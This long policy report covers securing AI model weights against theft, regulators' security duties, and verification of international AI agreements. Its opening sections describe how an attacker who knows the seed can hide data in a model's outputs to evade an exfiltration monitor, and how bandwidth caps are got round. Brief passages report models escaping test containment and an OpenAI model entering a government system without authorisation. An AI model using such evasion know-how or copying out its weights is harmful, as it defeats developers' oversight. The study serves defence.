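They tested it on four open models, using 250 honest answers from each to set up the monitor and another 250 prompts for the test. By resampling the test answers they made 1,000 streams of 250 for each setting. The results depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the random seed:

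| Attacker and model | Streams in which the monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| No seed, all four models | 100%, typically after 6–14 answers |
| Seed known, Llama-3.2-3B | 0%, 46% or 100%, rising with the amount of hidden data |
| Seed known, Qwen3-32B | 6%, 100% or 100% |
| Seed known, OLMoE-1B-7B | 0%, 0% or 2% |
| Seed known, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at every rate tested |

The monitor never raised an alarm on honest traffic. When the researchers used the 2025 paper's threshold rule as an immediate alarm, it went off in at least 98% of honest streams. That comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier paper let the operator decide how to combine the evidence.

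The two models on which the monitor mostly failed also produced the most differences when no one was tampering with them, which made the attacker's changes harder to detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could send 0.03 bits per token without detection. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, an attacker could steal a terabyte of weights at that rate in roughly 530 days, or in 33 days with 16-fold compression. Both figures assume that the attacker alters every answer the service sends, so a real theft would probably take longer, but 33 days is short enough to worry about.

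Keeping the seed on a separate machine would therefore help a lot. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that a developer can keep the seed secret once an attacker controls the server. Their 1% guarantee also holds only while the model, the hardware and the mix of customers' questions stay similar to those in the initial measurements. A developer that often updates its software would have to repeat the measurements each time and be sure that no attacker already had access.

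### Limits in use and in the SL5 draft

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its protections for Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, and security software can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic hoped to lower the limit until even a thief who had broken into much of the system would find it very hard to copy out the weights before being detected. It did not state the limit in the announcement. Anthropic said that setting up the controls also forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

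Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers on checking answers and the paper on compressing text, so the company evidently takes the approach seriously. But publishing a method is different from running it on a service with millions of customers, and both papers on checking answers tested only open models with at most 32 billion weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues makes the cap on outgoing data a physical part of the hardware around the enclaves that hold the weights. Under the draft's *Prevent Exfiltration* control, the cap should hold even if nobody detects the attack. Each organisation sets the cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

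A cap suits internal use better than a public service, because a company's staff and AI agents need less output than millions of customers. If a developer could manage with 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used the entire cap would need 4,000 days to extract 4 terabytes of weights, or 250 days with 16-fold compression. Suggested ways to save bandwidth include removing the model's reasoning, combining results before they leave, and sending out only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

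Greenblatt would add several independent devices to count the outgoing data, some made in different factories in case a supplier had tampered with one. These devices can be simple because they don't have to interpret the traffic. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* makes a similar distinction between two kinds of equipment that inspectors might use. A limit on the links between chips involves only the amount and rate of data, while a network tap usually records the contents.

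### Where a cap fails

A cap protects large files but does little for a small model. Some organisations run an open model with a private adapter, which may be only 100 megabytes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that a thief could steal such an adapter in 2.4 hours from a team whose cap is 1 gigabyte a day. A thief could also distil a large model into a smaller one on the developer's own machines and steal that, but this would occupy many chips for a long time, and somebody would probably notice.

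Heavy legitimate traffic raises the cap for everyone, including the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers a model with 1.8 trillion weights and 100 million daily users, of whom the thief controls up to 200,000. The thief can use at most a tenth of the data those accounts receive. Putting these upper limits into the paper's formula gives the following times:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
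|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The compression in the last column is more extreme than the experiments support, but even in the middle column the time falls from years to hours. Developers can avoid much of this problem by generating images, speech and video on separate servers. The language model then sends those servers a short description, and the tight cap applies to the description instead of the finished video.

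Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt suggested a building with thick walls and one entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five and watch one another. He thought that forcing thieves to steal the weights in person would already be a major gain, since hackers could no longer steal them from another country.

An intruder who controls the servers could also leave the weights where they are, run the model there without the developer's monitoring, and send out only the results. A cap limits how much the intruder can send, but a working cyberattack or a dangerous set of instructions may be short enough to fit under it.

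A cap on outgoing data also lets small secrets through. At 100 gigabytes a day, a megabyte of source code can leave in less than a second. Even the 0.03 bits per token that got past the October monitor would carry a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, the length of a long article, so developers should keep the keys to their backups away from servers that answer customers. A cap doesn't protect algorithmic insights either, because researchers can memorize them.

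## What regulators require and how they protect what they learn

The law requires much less of developers than the SL5 draft does. The European Union, California and New York each have rules on the security of model weights, but none clearly requires developers to defend against foreign intelligence services. The rules also require developers to tell public bodies about their models and defences. Hackers have broken into several regulators that held similar material about other industries.

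### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure behind them. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each signatory to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This description matches RAND's OC3 almost word for word, so the code in effect requires SL3. Each signatory must also cover any other attackers it expects, so it has to judge for itself whether to expect an attack by a foreign state.

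Signatories of the code must also plan for insiders, including senior managers, researchers and an AI model that copies out its own weights. Anthropic signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so regulators could reasonably ask how Anthropic reconciles the two.

The required controls include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption in storage and transit, limits on the rate of output, and background checks on people who could access the weights. A company can substitute other measures that serve the same purpose. It needs regular outside security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, which the company will usually judge for itself.

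The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The argument is that stealing a model adds little danger once an equally good one is free to download. Since open models trail closed ones by only months, a model may lose this protection within a year of its release.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, which is voluntary.

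### California and New York

California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) doesn't specify which attackers those defences must stop, so a company can comply by promising modest defences and providing them.

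New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes almost the same duty. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Ten professionals with €1 million; insiders | The developer decides | The developer decides |
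| Who checks | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours, with the same condition |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

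Because of the condition in the third row, a developer wouldn't have to report a theft to either state if a foreign intelligence service stole its model and used it quietly. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office.

The fines also differ widely. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, much less than a serious security programme costs.

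Both state laws were stricter in earlier versions. Late changes to California's SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes annual third-party audits from 2030, which the final law lacks. New York's original bill listed unauthorised access to model weights as a reportable incident, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Such an incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, and fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations (Willkie, 2025).

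The original New York bill also required reasonable technical and physical protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough. The replacement is hardly more specific about security, but the firm's later note, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says that the financial regulator has broad authority to make rules. The regulator might use that authority to specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

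Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An equally dangerous model trained with less computing power could therefore fall outside these rules. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definition, starting by January 2027.

### Bills that would add inspectors

Neither state sends anyone to check a developer's security. Two pending bills would add outside checks. One, a New York proposal from May 2026, would require third parties to verify compliance, but it was still in committee and had no co-sponsors when Smith Moses (2026) listed it.

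Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, says in a press release on Capitol Releases that he wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results.

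An auditor also needs a standard to check against. If that standard is only the developer's own framework, a company that promises modest defences will pass.

These proposals depend on having enough qualified inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a requirement for assessment before release is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. It also questions the need for a new industry of private assessors. Because there are only about five frontier companies, the government might do the work faster and more independently.

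### RAND's models for enforcing security

RAND studied security rules in seven American settings, including the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, to see what might work for AI. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, describe four options:

| Model | How it would check | Strongest sanction | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
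|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards backed by law | Inspections, audits and government hackers | Suspending operations | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the federal government | Third-party audits and regular scans | Losing the authorisation to sell | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Third-party audits and regular scans | Losing the certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
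| Self-regulation with government help | No formal checks | None | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on the case studies and interviews with experts. Mitch and colleagues think the first option has the best chance of protecting models from foreign states, because a regulator that companies can't opt out of can set the strictest standards. The procurement and certification options have to keep their standards low enough that companies will join. But an industry body may understand better which controls are practical, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them.

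The EU comes closest to RAND's first regulatory model, but it plans for an attacker two classes below the strongest. California and New York use an approach RAND didn't include. Companies set their own rules and face fines for breaking them, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Under RAND's first option, government hackers test developers' defences and write down every weakness they find. This also leaves the regulator with a list of ways to break into each company it tests.

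### What regulators and evaluators come to hold

The AI Office already receives material that a spy would want. Signatories of the code must give it an unredacted report on each model, unless national security law forbids that. The report describes the attackers the company has planned for, all its security measures and how they meet the security goal. It also includes any available outside security reviews. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of its ten controls from the public, but under the code it would have to describe all its measures to the AI Office.

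The reports may also contain algorithmic insights. Companies must describe developments that materially change the risks, and the code's examples include new scaling laws, more efficient architectures and better methods for distributed training. They must also outline the techniques they plan to use over the next six months. A rival who read a company's reports could learn where it is heading, even if the reports leave out the details.

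California and New York hold less information. Large developers send them summaries of the risks from models used internally, normally every three months. A foreign agency that obtained these summaries could still learn that a company has a powerful unreleased model and roughly what it can do, which would help the agency decide which companies to attack.

Evaluators hold the most sensitive findings. To measure how much a model could help a criminal, they often need a version with few or no safeguards, and sometimes access to its internal calculations. Their tests may produce working cyberattacks, records of dangerous biological advice or methods for getting past a model's safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within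 one business day, but until then anyone who obtained CAISI's notes could have used them to attack users.

A breach at an evaluator could therefore do harm even if nobody steals the weights. An intruder with the evaluator's password could use the unprotected model, much as the labelling contractors used Mythos Preview. A thief could also take the evaluator's private test questions. If developers then trained on them, deliberately or by accident, a dangerous model might look safer than it is.

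### Three breaches at public bodies

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They used a flaw in the part that accepts test filings. Some companies had entered real results in these filings before announcing them, though the SEC didn't need real figures there. According to the SEC's complaint of January 2019, traders used the stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but didn't disclose the breach until September 2017.

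The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, discovered in February 2025 that intruders were reading its email through an administrator's account. Bloomberg reported that the intrusion began in mid-2023 and exposed about 150,000 messages from around 100 officials. The OCC told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then reportedly sent the OCC less information electronically.

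The third case ended better. In January 2024 an intruder used a flaw in a remote-access device to reach a system at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The system held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, which are closer to what an AI regulator would hold than the data in the other two cases. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder didn't have access to the keys. But CISA was still storing the files six months after the law behind its chemical security programme had lapsed.

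After the OCC breach, two of the largest banks held information back, even though banks have little choice about supervision. AI regulators could face the same problem. Developers in California and New York can withhold information more easily than banks, because they largely decide how detailed their frameworks and summaries are. Those states' laws punish false statements, but a developer that doesn't trust the state's computers can write vaguely without lying. In Europe a company could do the same up to a point, although the AI Office can demand more information.

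The risk of a breach also grows with the number of recipients. If a developer sends sensitive reports to six public bodies and evaluators, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is about 26%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why securing most of the recipients isn't enough.

### How secure the AI bodies are

None of the three main bodies appears to have published an outside assessment of its defences. Public evidence about those defences comes mostly from legal duties, recruitment rules and accidents.

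Article 78 of the AI Act limits the AI Office and other authorities to data they strictly need. They must protect this data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Following these rules would address the mistakes made in the EDGAR and CISA cases. Companies send their reports through a channel that the AI Office considers secure enough, but the OCC's experience suggests that the greater danger comes later, when officials discuss a report by email.

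The AI Office also lacks staff. The code's chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act, and complained that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. More staff would improve supervision but would also increase the number of people who see confidential information.

The British AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Its staff must pass security checks, and some posts need higher clearance, according to its job advertisements. It has no regulatory powers, so developers give it access voluntarily and could stop if they lost confidence in it. Its most serious public failure came in July 2026, when it failed to contain models in its hacking tests and they attacked real targets. The institute published a detailed account, which suggests it is honest, but the incident also shows that a skilled evaluator can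 set up a dangerous test badly.

CAISI belongs to NIST, which writes the catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. That expertise should help, but the OCC was also subject to federal security rules.

California and New York both require officials by law to protect the reports they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services must take all necessary precautions to limit reports on internal models to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions". Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, but they also let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, where protection may be weaker. California requires officials to strongly consider the security risks before sharing a report, while New York leaves this to their discretion.

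### Collecting less and reading on site

Regulators can't leak information they don't hold. Under the EU code, companies keep the detailed description of a model's architecture and hand it over only on request. California's law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

A regulator that receives only a summary sees what the company chose to include, and may not know what else to ask for. The company could also alter the full version before an investigation. If the regulator stored a hash of the full version, the company could keep the document itself and the regulator could still easily detect any later change. The hash wouldn't show whether the document was true in the first place.

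Officials can also read the most sensitive documents, such as the security plan, at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions. A hacker who broke into the regulator's email would then find the conclusions but not the documents. But the developer would control the room, could see which pages interested the officials and might delay a visit. Officials would need a legal right to arrive at short notice and to take copies when they suspected a violation, because they would be unlikely to win a court case from memory alone.

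### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors could also work inside a company and test its models on the company's own systems. The EU code doesn't go that far, but it generally requires outside evaluators for the most capable models and sets terms for their access. The developer has to give them enough information, computing power and time. The code describes 20 business days as suitable for most tests. The evaluators must have their own security protocols and agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

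Under the code, developers can't store or analyse the questions and answers from evaluators' test runs without permission. This keeps the evaluators' questions private, but it could stop a developer from noticing that an intruder is using an evaluator's account.

Putting assessors inside the company has a clear security advantage over sending files to a regulator, because the material stays on the developer's systems, behind whatever monitoring and access controls the developer has. A small team of assessors would only slightly increase the number of insiders whom a spy could bribe or deceive. If the assessors' work covered security, this arrangement would also answer Anthropic's complaint that RAND had judged its security without seeing its internal systems.

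On-site assessors might also find gaps in a company's defences that its documents don't mention because the company hasn't noticed them.

Assessors who work inside a developer may not stay independent. If the developer chooses them and can decline to renew the arrangement, those who want to stay have a reason to be lenient. Working beside the company's staff every day may also lead them to adopt the company's views. For this reason, the US nuclear regulator moves the inspectors it stations at power plants after at most seven years. Narrow redactions can protect real secrets, but a developer that can delay a report could hold back a warning until after the model's release.

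Government evaluators inside the companies could keep the security advantage without depending on the companies to invite them. They would need the power to choose what they examine and a way to report a serious danger without the company's permission. They would also have to resist pressure from a government that wanted its country's companies to win an AI race.

### Vetting and breach reports

Vetting protects against a planted or compromised inspector, and anyone who reads several companies' security plans should face checks at least as strict as those on the developers' own staff. A government agency should decide who passes, with a right of appeal, because developers who could reject inspectors on security grounds might use that power to keep out critics. Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of candidates for the AI Office, which already struggles to recruit specialists. Private evaluators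 can't simply order government clearances for their staff, which makes vetting harder still for them.

Requiring a regulator to report breaches to the affected developers would barely reduce its independence. The EU code gives a company five days to report stolen weights, but it doesn't require the AI Office to warn the company if someone steals the company's security plan. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to do so either. Federal agencies have to tell Congress about major incidents, but Congress can't secure a developer's systems. A developer that learned of a theft within a day could cancel an evaluator's access, fix the weaknesses described in the stolen report and watch for an attack. If the regulator waited as long as the SEC did, the attackers would have most of a year to use what they had taken.

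## Why agreements between rivals need security as well as verification

Rival states can't order each other to open their records the way a regulator can order a domestic company, so each has to consent to whatever the other inspects. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals too much, the two states can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone.

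Iraq's dispute with the United States after the 1991 Gulf War shows how verification can fail when a government fears that inspections will help its enemies. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to seek access, because the same office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam also had reason to fear inspections, because the US was helping his opponents to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of guilt, and the US invaded in 2003.

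Rivals can verify limits on some weapons without revealing much else. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies. Countries could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to military use, so checking would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

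Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves and judged the trade-off mostly from what officials wrote and said, so other causes may matter. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### Two states that cap training

Suppose two states agree that nobody in either country will train a model with more than a set number of operations. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), each state must know that the other has described its declared computing accurately and that it has no large-scale undeclared computing, in known or hidden data centres.

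Satellites can see large data centres, just as they can see battleships. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in restraining the military use of such technology without giving up its civilian value.

Each state would therefore need some access to the other's data centres, but each would refuse to reveal much of what its own contain. The most obvious secrets are the weights, training code and data. A state might also hide a site's layout, because knowing it would help an attacker, or any work done for its intelligence agencies on the same machines. It might not want a rival to see how poorly it protects its models or how few chips it has, just as Britain did not want rivals to see how small its war stocks were.

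Coe and Vaynman's model makes it possible to work out when an acceptable inspection exists. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, a state will comply if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] · *R* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret training run succeeds within three months, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors catch it if it hasn't succeeded. *R* is what the cheat loses if the deal collapses, *G* is the value of success, and *k* is the cost of trying. In this model, success becomes known, so the cheat loses *R* even after succeeding.

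The figures below are invented. If *R* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10%, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of catching a secret run each quarter. If *λ* is 20%, they need at least an 88% chance. The deal is also worth 10 to the inspecting state, which must value it more than any secrets it picks up.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a secret run | Value of secrets learned | Value if equipment hides most secrets |
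|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Power meters and chip counts | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Logs of every large job | 40% | 15 | 3 |
| Full checks of code and weights | 95% | 40 | 12 |

At *λ* = 10%, no inspection works without protective equipment, because the first two catch too little and the last two reveal too much. With the equipment, both sides can accept checking the logs. At *λ* = 20%, no inspection is acceptable even with the equipment, because only full checks would catch enough and they still reveal too much. Each state has to pass this test for the other. The appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article shows that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

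The states could also exclude their most sensitive sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors into reactors and centrifuge plants, but not into the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Coe and Vaynman think such gaps can be acceptable, since monitoring only has to be good enough to deter cheating. An AI agreement that exempted military data centres would need to limit how many chips they held, or a state could train the forbidden model there.

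### How theft undermines the cap

Weak security makes cheating easier. A secret project that starts from stolen weights can skip most of the training and may be small enough to hide. If that raises its quarterly chance of success from 10% to 20%, inspections that were good enough before the theft are no longer sufficient. Stolen algorithmic insights have a similar effect, because a state with better methods can train a stronger model under the same cap.

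A state outside the agreement could get around a training cap by stealing a finished model. The risk of theft also gives the leading state less reason to limit its own training, because a rival's restraint is worth little if that rival can steal the leader's best model. The cap would therefore probably need minimum security rules for every developer it covers.

Monitoring equipment gives spies a new target, because a hacked monitor could leak a model's secrets or falsely report that nothing is wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines processors that would sit beside AI chips and report on their use or restrict it. An attacker might need to tamper with only one of these devices to steal a model, whereas secretly training a large model would require tampering with many.

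As with the chip tests in the SL5 draft, sampling is much more likely to detect tampering when many devices have been altered than when only one has. If inspectors test one device in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if there is just one. Testing may be enough to protect the cap, but protecting the weights requires other measures, such as limits on what each monitor can send out.

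States may also distrust the monitor's designer. People have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards on purpose. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each make a processor to the same specification and that all data pass through both. If the outputs don't match, the device locks. A hidden flaw in one processor then shouldn't be enough to make the device produce false outputs, as long as the other bloc's processor is sound. In their example, duplication raises the security hardware's share of the total cost from 5% to 10%.

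But the part that compares the two outputs still needs a casing that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie propose nesting several casings, each made by a different bloc. They also worry that a bloc could build a flaw into a processor and use it to shut down its rival's chips, so neither side should accept a processor made only by the other.

### Checks that answer yes or no

Nuclear negotiators have already worked on inspections that reveal very little. In the early talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the US demanded inspections anywhere at any time. It later decided it couldn't accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories.

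The 1987 treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. As Coe and Vaynman describe it, the US proposed to monitor one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles built there. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the US thought the inspections would catch enough.

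Warheads are harder to check because the radiation that identifies a real one also reveals how it is built. From 1996 to 2002, the US, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on detectors with an "information barrier". A computer in a sealed box analyses the radiation and shows inspectors only a green or red light. The host may fear that the box stores the measurements, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. No treaty has used such a device to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

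In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without relying on a computer to keep its design secret. The host loads a set of detectors with hidden counts chosen so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. If a real warhead would add 300 to one detector and the total is 1,000, the host starts that detector at 700. The inspector sees 1,000 on every detector and learns nothing about the design, but a fake produces uneven totals.

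A dishonest host could preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. The host must therefore prepare two identical sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the disputed warhead and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. A host who rigs one set has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping it through five rounds.

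An AI inspection could use the same principle to reveal only whether a training run stayed under the cap. But a warhead is a single object that inspectors can seal and count, while a data centre can run a different program an hour after the check. Checking one declared run doesn't rule out undeclared ones.

### Approval by several key holders

States can also share control of a model without having to trust each other with it. One way is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among *n* holders, any *m* of whom can together restore it. In the simplest version, where *m* is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any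 height. Curves of higher degree allow larger values of *m*.

The choice of *m* determines whether misuse or deadlock is the greater danger. In this example, each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

| Holders who must approve | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
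| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

When the holders belong to rival states, requiring three of five shares no longer looks best. If each state has two shares and a neutral country has one, either state could act with only the neutral country's help. Requiring four shares gives both states a veto. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for monitoring systems that can also restrict chips, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

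Requiring approval to decrypt the model no longer protects it once a decrypted copy leaks, so the machine that reassembles the key and runs the model needs at least as much protection as the key shares.

### Splitting a model between rivals

Another approach is to split the model between parties. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) imagine that Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the information Alice needs to adjust her weights. Neither can run or train the model without the other.

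Cryptography offers stronger guarantees than splitting a model between parties, but it was far too slow. Martic and colleagues cite an overhead of more than 1,000 times for computing on encrypted numbers and more than 24 times for several parties computing jointly on secret shares. Splitting a model adds little computation, but one party might rebuild the missing part by retraining.

To see how hard this would be, they trained models, erased one part at a time and measured how much training it took to recover the original performance. They assumed the attacker had all the training data. Two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% as much training as they had originally. The number of missing weights hardly mattered, though their type and position did. Models that learned to play games were harder to restore, partly because the attacker had to gather new experience.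 Giving one of them the original model's stored experience made recovery much easier.

If a model cost $100 million to train, 40% of that is $40 million, which a state would gladly pay. Martic and colleagues also tried only a few retraining methods and warn that much faster ones probably exist. An attacker who settled for slightly worse performance could often finish much sooner, and one who had recorded the data passing between the two parts might be even faster.

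Splitting the model could be more useful alongside a training cap, because inspectors might notice a retraining run 40% as large as the original. But it would be slow over long distances, because each token the model writes needs a round trip between the two parts. If the round trip takes 0.2 seconds, a 500-token answer takes at least 100 seconds. Rivals would probably have to keep both parts in one building and agree on who guards it.

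The idea remains mostly untested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that there has been little work on splitting for this purpose and describes shared control through trusted hardware as still hypothetical.

### Logs and incident reports

Rivals can cooperate on a smaller scale by keeping records that neither can secretly change. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If a state sends its rival the latest hash every day, it can't change an old entry without changing every later hash, including ones the rival already has. The rival learns almost nothing from the hashes, but in a dispute it can ask to see part of the log and check whether anyone has altered it. The log can still contain false entries or leave out training runs.

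Such a log would help after an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American cyberattack. The US would need to warn them quickly and convincingly without revealing the software flaw the model had used.

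A first message could include the name of the affected network, the time the intrusion began and instructions for recognising the model's traffic. A digital signature would show that the message came from the US government, and the hash of the incident log would make any later changes to the log detectable. None of this would prove that the intrusion was an accident, because a state could attack on purpose and then use the channel to apologise. The receiving state would still need to carry out its own investigation.

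The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it shortly before the two presidents met in Washington, in talks that left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The White House then announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. China's State Council confirmed the channel but kept the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

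The announcements left out most of what would make the channel useful. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, the day before leaders gathered in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

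After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). They don't appear to have published rules for the incident channel either.

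The channel could still be a useful start because it requires little disclosure. EconoTimes also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. A training cap would require much more disclosure. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

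### When better security makes agreement harder

A leading state that feels safe from theft may see less reason to negotiate. In the earlier example, each state loses 10 if the deal collapses. If better security lets the leader keep its advantage without a deal, and it would therefore lose only 7, inspectors need a 52% chance of catching a secret run instead of 33%. However, the trailing state may become more eager for a deal because it can no longer expect to catch up by stealing. The US has little reason to feel that secure yet, since OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

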